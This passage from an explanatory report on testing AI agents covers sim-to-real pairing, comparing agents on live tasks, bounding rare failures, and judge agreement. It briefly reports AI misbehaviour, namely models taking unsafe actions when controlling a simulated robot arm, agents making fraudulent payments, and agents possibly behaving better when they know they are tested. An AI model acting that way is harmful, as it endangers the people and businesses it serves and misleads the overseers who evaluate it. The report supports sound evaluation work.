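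The researchers repeatedly drew 60 of these objects as the paired set and added as many as 700 simulated objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores on the pairs was 0.72. The 90% confidence interval averaged 0.16 in width, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Getting the same precision without simulation would have required over 25% more real testing.

A second policy could handle many kinds of object. When objects started in any of four positions, the correlation was 0.59, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20%. When the researchers excluded the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of trials. The simulator predicted that one position was harder than the others, but not which objects the robot would drop when they started in the easier positions. A simulator that appears useful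 across a wide range of tasks may therefore be no help on a narrower range.

The savings were modest even though the researchers had matched the cameras, the table and the robot's position. The extra simulated objects also came from a different collection than the real ones, but the statistical guarantee assumes that both sets represent the same population.

For a language-model agent, a pair would be the same task with the same instructions in both settings, as in Zhou and colleagues' study with simulated and real customers. Badithela and colleagues compared each real trial with the average of many simulated ones, which reduces disagreements due to chance. Agent testers could do the same by running each task several times in simulation.

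### Comparing agents while the world changes

Suppose agent A passes 60 of 100 live web tasks on Monday, and agent B passes 50 of the same 100 on Thursday. B may be worse, but products might also have sold out between the two runs, or several sites might have started blocking bots.

If both agents attempt each task within the same hour, such changes affect both. The tester can then focus on the tasks that only one agent passed. If A alone passes 15 and B alone passes 5, A's lead is still 10 points, but its 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would give a margin of 14 points, too wide to show which agent is better.

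Agents that run at the same time can affect each other's results. If one agent buys the last ticket to a concert, the other can't buy it. The tester should give each agent its own accounts and alternate which one starts. In a shop with only one till, the agents have to take turns, and the tester should assign whole days or weeks to them at random.

Testing on one day is not enough, however many tasks the agents attempt, because an agent may happen to suit that day's conditions. A tester could run both agents on ten days and treat each day's difference as a single result. If A does better on nine of the ten days, that is fairly strong evidence that A is better, because two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. Real conditions can change a lot over time. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in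 use than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of that variation.

Related results within a day should also count as one result, like the questions about a single election. If a payment company's outage causes 40 orders to fail, the tester can report the results with and without those orders, and count the 40 failures as one result when calculating the margin of error.

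SayDo's robot benchmark had 11,480 episodes but only 11 tasks, so Alt calculated the uncertainty from the differences between tasks. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% when models answered a chat question about an imagined robot to 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. The 95% interval for the increase was 22 to 43 percentage points. The rate rose in all 11 tasks. If the setting made no difference and each task's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 11 would move in the same direction about once in 1,000 times (2 / 2<sup>11</sup>).

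The ranking of models changed too. In chat, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about as safe as the two GPT models, but with the simulated arm it was nearly as unsafe as the worst model. Alt compared only chat and simulation, so the ranking could change again with a real robot.

### How rare a behaviour could still be

A tester who never sees a behaviour can't conclude that its rate is zero. If an agent does something with probability *p* in each run, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a fraudulent payment, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a shop that handles 10,000 invoices a year would make about 30 such payments. The tester would need about 30,000 runs without a fraudulent payment to lower the limit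 to one in 10,000.

The runs must be independent and resemble the agent's real work. A tester who runs ten scenarios 100 times each has 1,000 runs but only ten situations. If the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the situation and no run shows the behaviour being tested for, up to 26% of similar situations could still trigger it, at 95% confidence (0.74<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05). 1,000 clean runs in simulation put an upper limit only on the rate in simulation. Pairing doesn't help much with rare behaviours, because 60 paired tasks will probably include no examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

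The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that their own method has this limit. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. They suggest including more of the situations where failures are likely, then correcting the final estimate for this.

For example, suppose 1% of a shop's emails ask for a change of bank details. A tester could run 1,000 of these instead of ordinary emails. If the agent handles all of them safely, the limit on its failure rate is 0.3% of such requests, or 0.003% of all emails. This is far more informative than testing 1,000 random emails, but only about this form of fraud. The tester has to know in advance which emails are risky, so the sample will miss any attack that nobody anticipated.

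### How errors compound

The simulated user or website is only one source of error in a test. *Measurement Without Validity* argues that errors in the tasks, the simulation and the scoring multiply. It gives each a validity between 0 and 1:

*V*<sub>total</sub> ≤ *V*<sub>tasks</sub> × *V*<sub>simulation</sub> × *V*<sub>judgement</sub>

If a test loses 30% of its validity through badly chosen tasks, 20% through the simulation and 25% through the scoring, at most 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). The paper presents this calculation as an unproven heuristic.

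The formula proved difficult to apply to actual benchmarks. The paper puts task validity at 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks, but it bases this figure on the benchmark's airline tasks, 38% of which were passed by an agent that did nothing. The paper puts the validity of the simulated customer at 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, based on the calibration errors reported earlier.

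The paper gives no figure for judgement. It would measure this by how well different judges agree, but a program that checks a database always gives the same result for the same input, even when its rule is wrong. For example, a program that looks for the word "Paris" would accept an answer stating that Paris is not the capital of France. Without a figure for judgement, the paper calculates no total for any of the five benchmark configurations it covers.

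Judges can also appear more reliable than they are. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement between judges that corrects for chance. The simplest such measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The ClawBench audit described earlier shows why agreement rates need to be corrected for chance. On GPT-5.4's runs, the judge agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly less than the 86% expected by chance, so kappa is −0.08. On Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, agreement was only eight points higher, at 93%, but kappa is 0.85, so the judge was reliable for that model but not for GPT-5.4.

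The survey's author chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share without such a measure may not be typical of the field.

Multiplying the three numbers can mislead even when all are available, because errors can cancel. For example, an easy simulated customer may raise a score while a strict grader lowers it. The formula also combines two separate questions, whether a simulation reproduces agents' real scores and whether it ranks the agents correctly. The paper recommends measuring the simulation with a form of intraclass correlation that requires simulated and real scores to agree, and proposes a minimum of 0.70. Simulation X from the first table would get 0.52 and fail, although it ranks all four agents correctly.

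The argument is more useful as a guide to what testers should check. If an agent can pass a task by doing nothing, an accurate simulated customer doesn't fix that flaw. A faulty grader will also stay faulty when real customers replace simulated ones.

### What a report of a live test should disclose

Other researchers can't repeat a live test exactly, so they depend on the tester's account to judge it. *Measurement Without Validity* recommends that testers check simulated users against real people from several groups, and always report how well judges agree and why they chose that measure of agreement. Combined with the problems described above, this suggests the following list:

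| What to disclose | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| The model version, harness, tools and instructions, and whether the agent knew about the test | which system the result applies to, and whether it was on its best behaviour |
| Which data, events, people and consequences were live, and the dates of every run | which parts of the result depend on the tester's own design or on conditions that have since changed |
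| How the tester chose the tasks, and which ones the tester dropped or replaced | whether the tasks represent the agent's real work |
| Every attempt, including rehearsals and abandoned runs, and the rule for stopping | whether the published run was one success among many failures |
| Who or what judged the runs, and how well judges agreed beyond chance | whether a pass means that the agent did the task |
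| Every human intervention and every action that software blocked | how much the agent achieved alone, and what it would have done without limits |
| The number of independent days, sites and customers, and any events that affected many runs | how wide the margin of error should be |
| Results on the same tasks in simulation, with the number of disagreements in each direction | whether cheaper simulated tests can replace some of the live ones |
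| The cost, and any harm or inconvenience to outsiders | whether the test was worth repeating |

Testers should also publish a prediction before the live test begins. The OpenAI researchers registered their hypotheses and fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Readers can therefore see that one hypothesis failed. A tester who compares simulation with reality only afterwards can easily choose the measure on which the two agree best.

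Logs are the most useful part of such a report, because other people can search them for problems the tester didn't consider. If the logs contain private messages, the tester can remove names or let an independent reviewer read the logs.

These details can change how readers interpret a good result. Suppose an owner reports that a shop agent correctly handled 216 of 240 supplier emails, or 90%. The breakdown by supplier shows that one wholesaler, which always uses the same form, sent 130 of the emails, and that the agent handled 128 of those correctly. The agent got only 88 of the other 110 right, or 80%, which is a better guide to how it will do with a new supplier.
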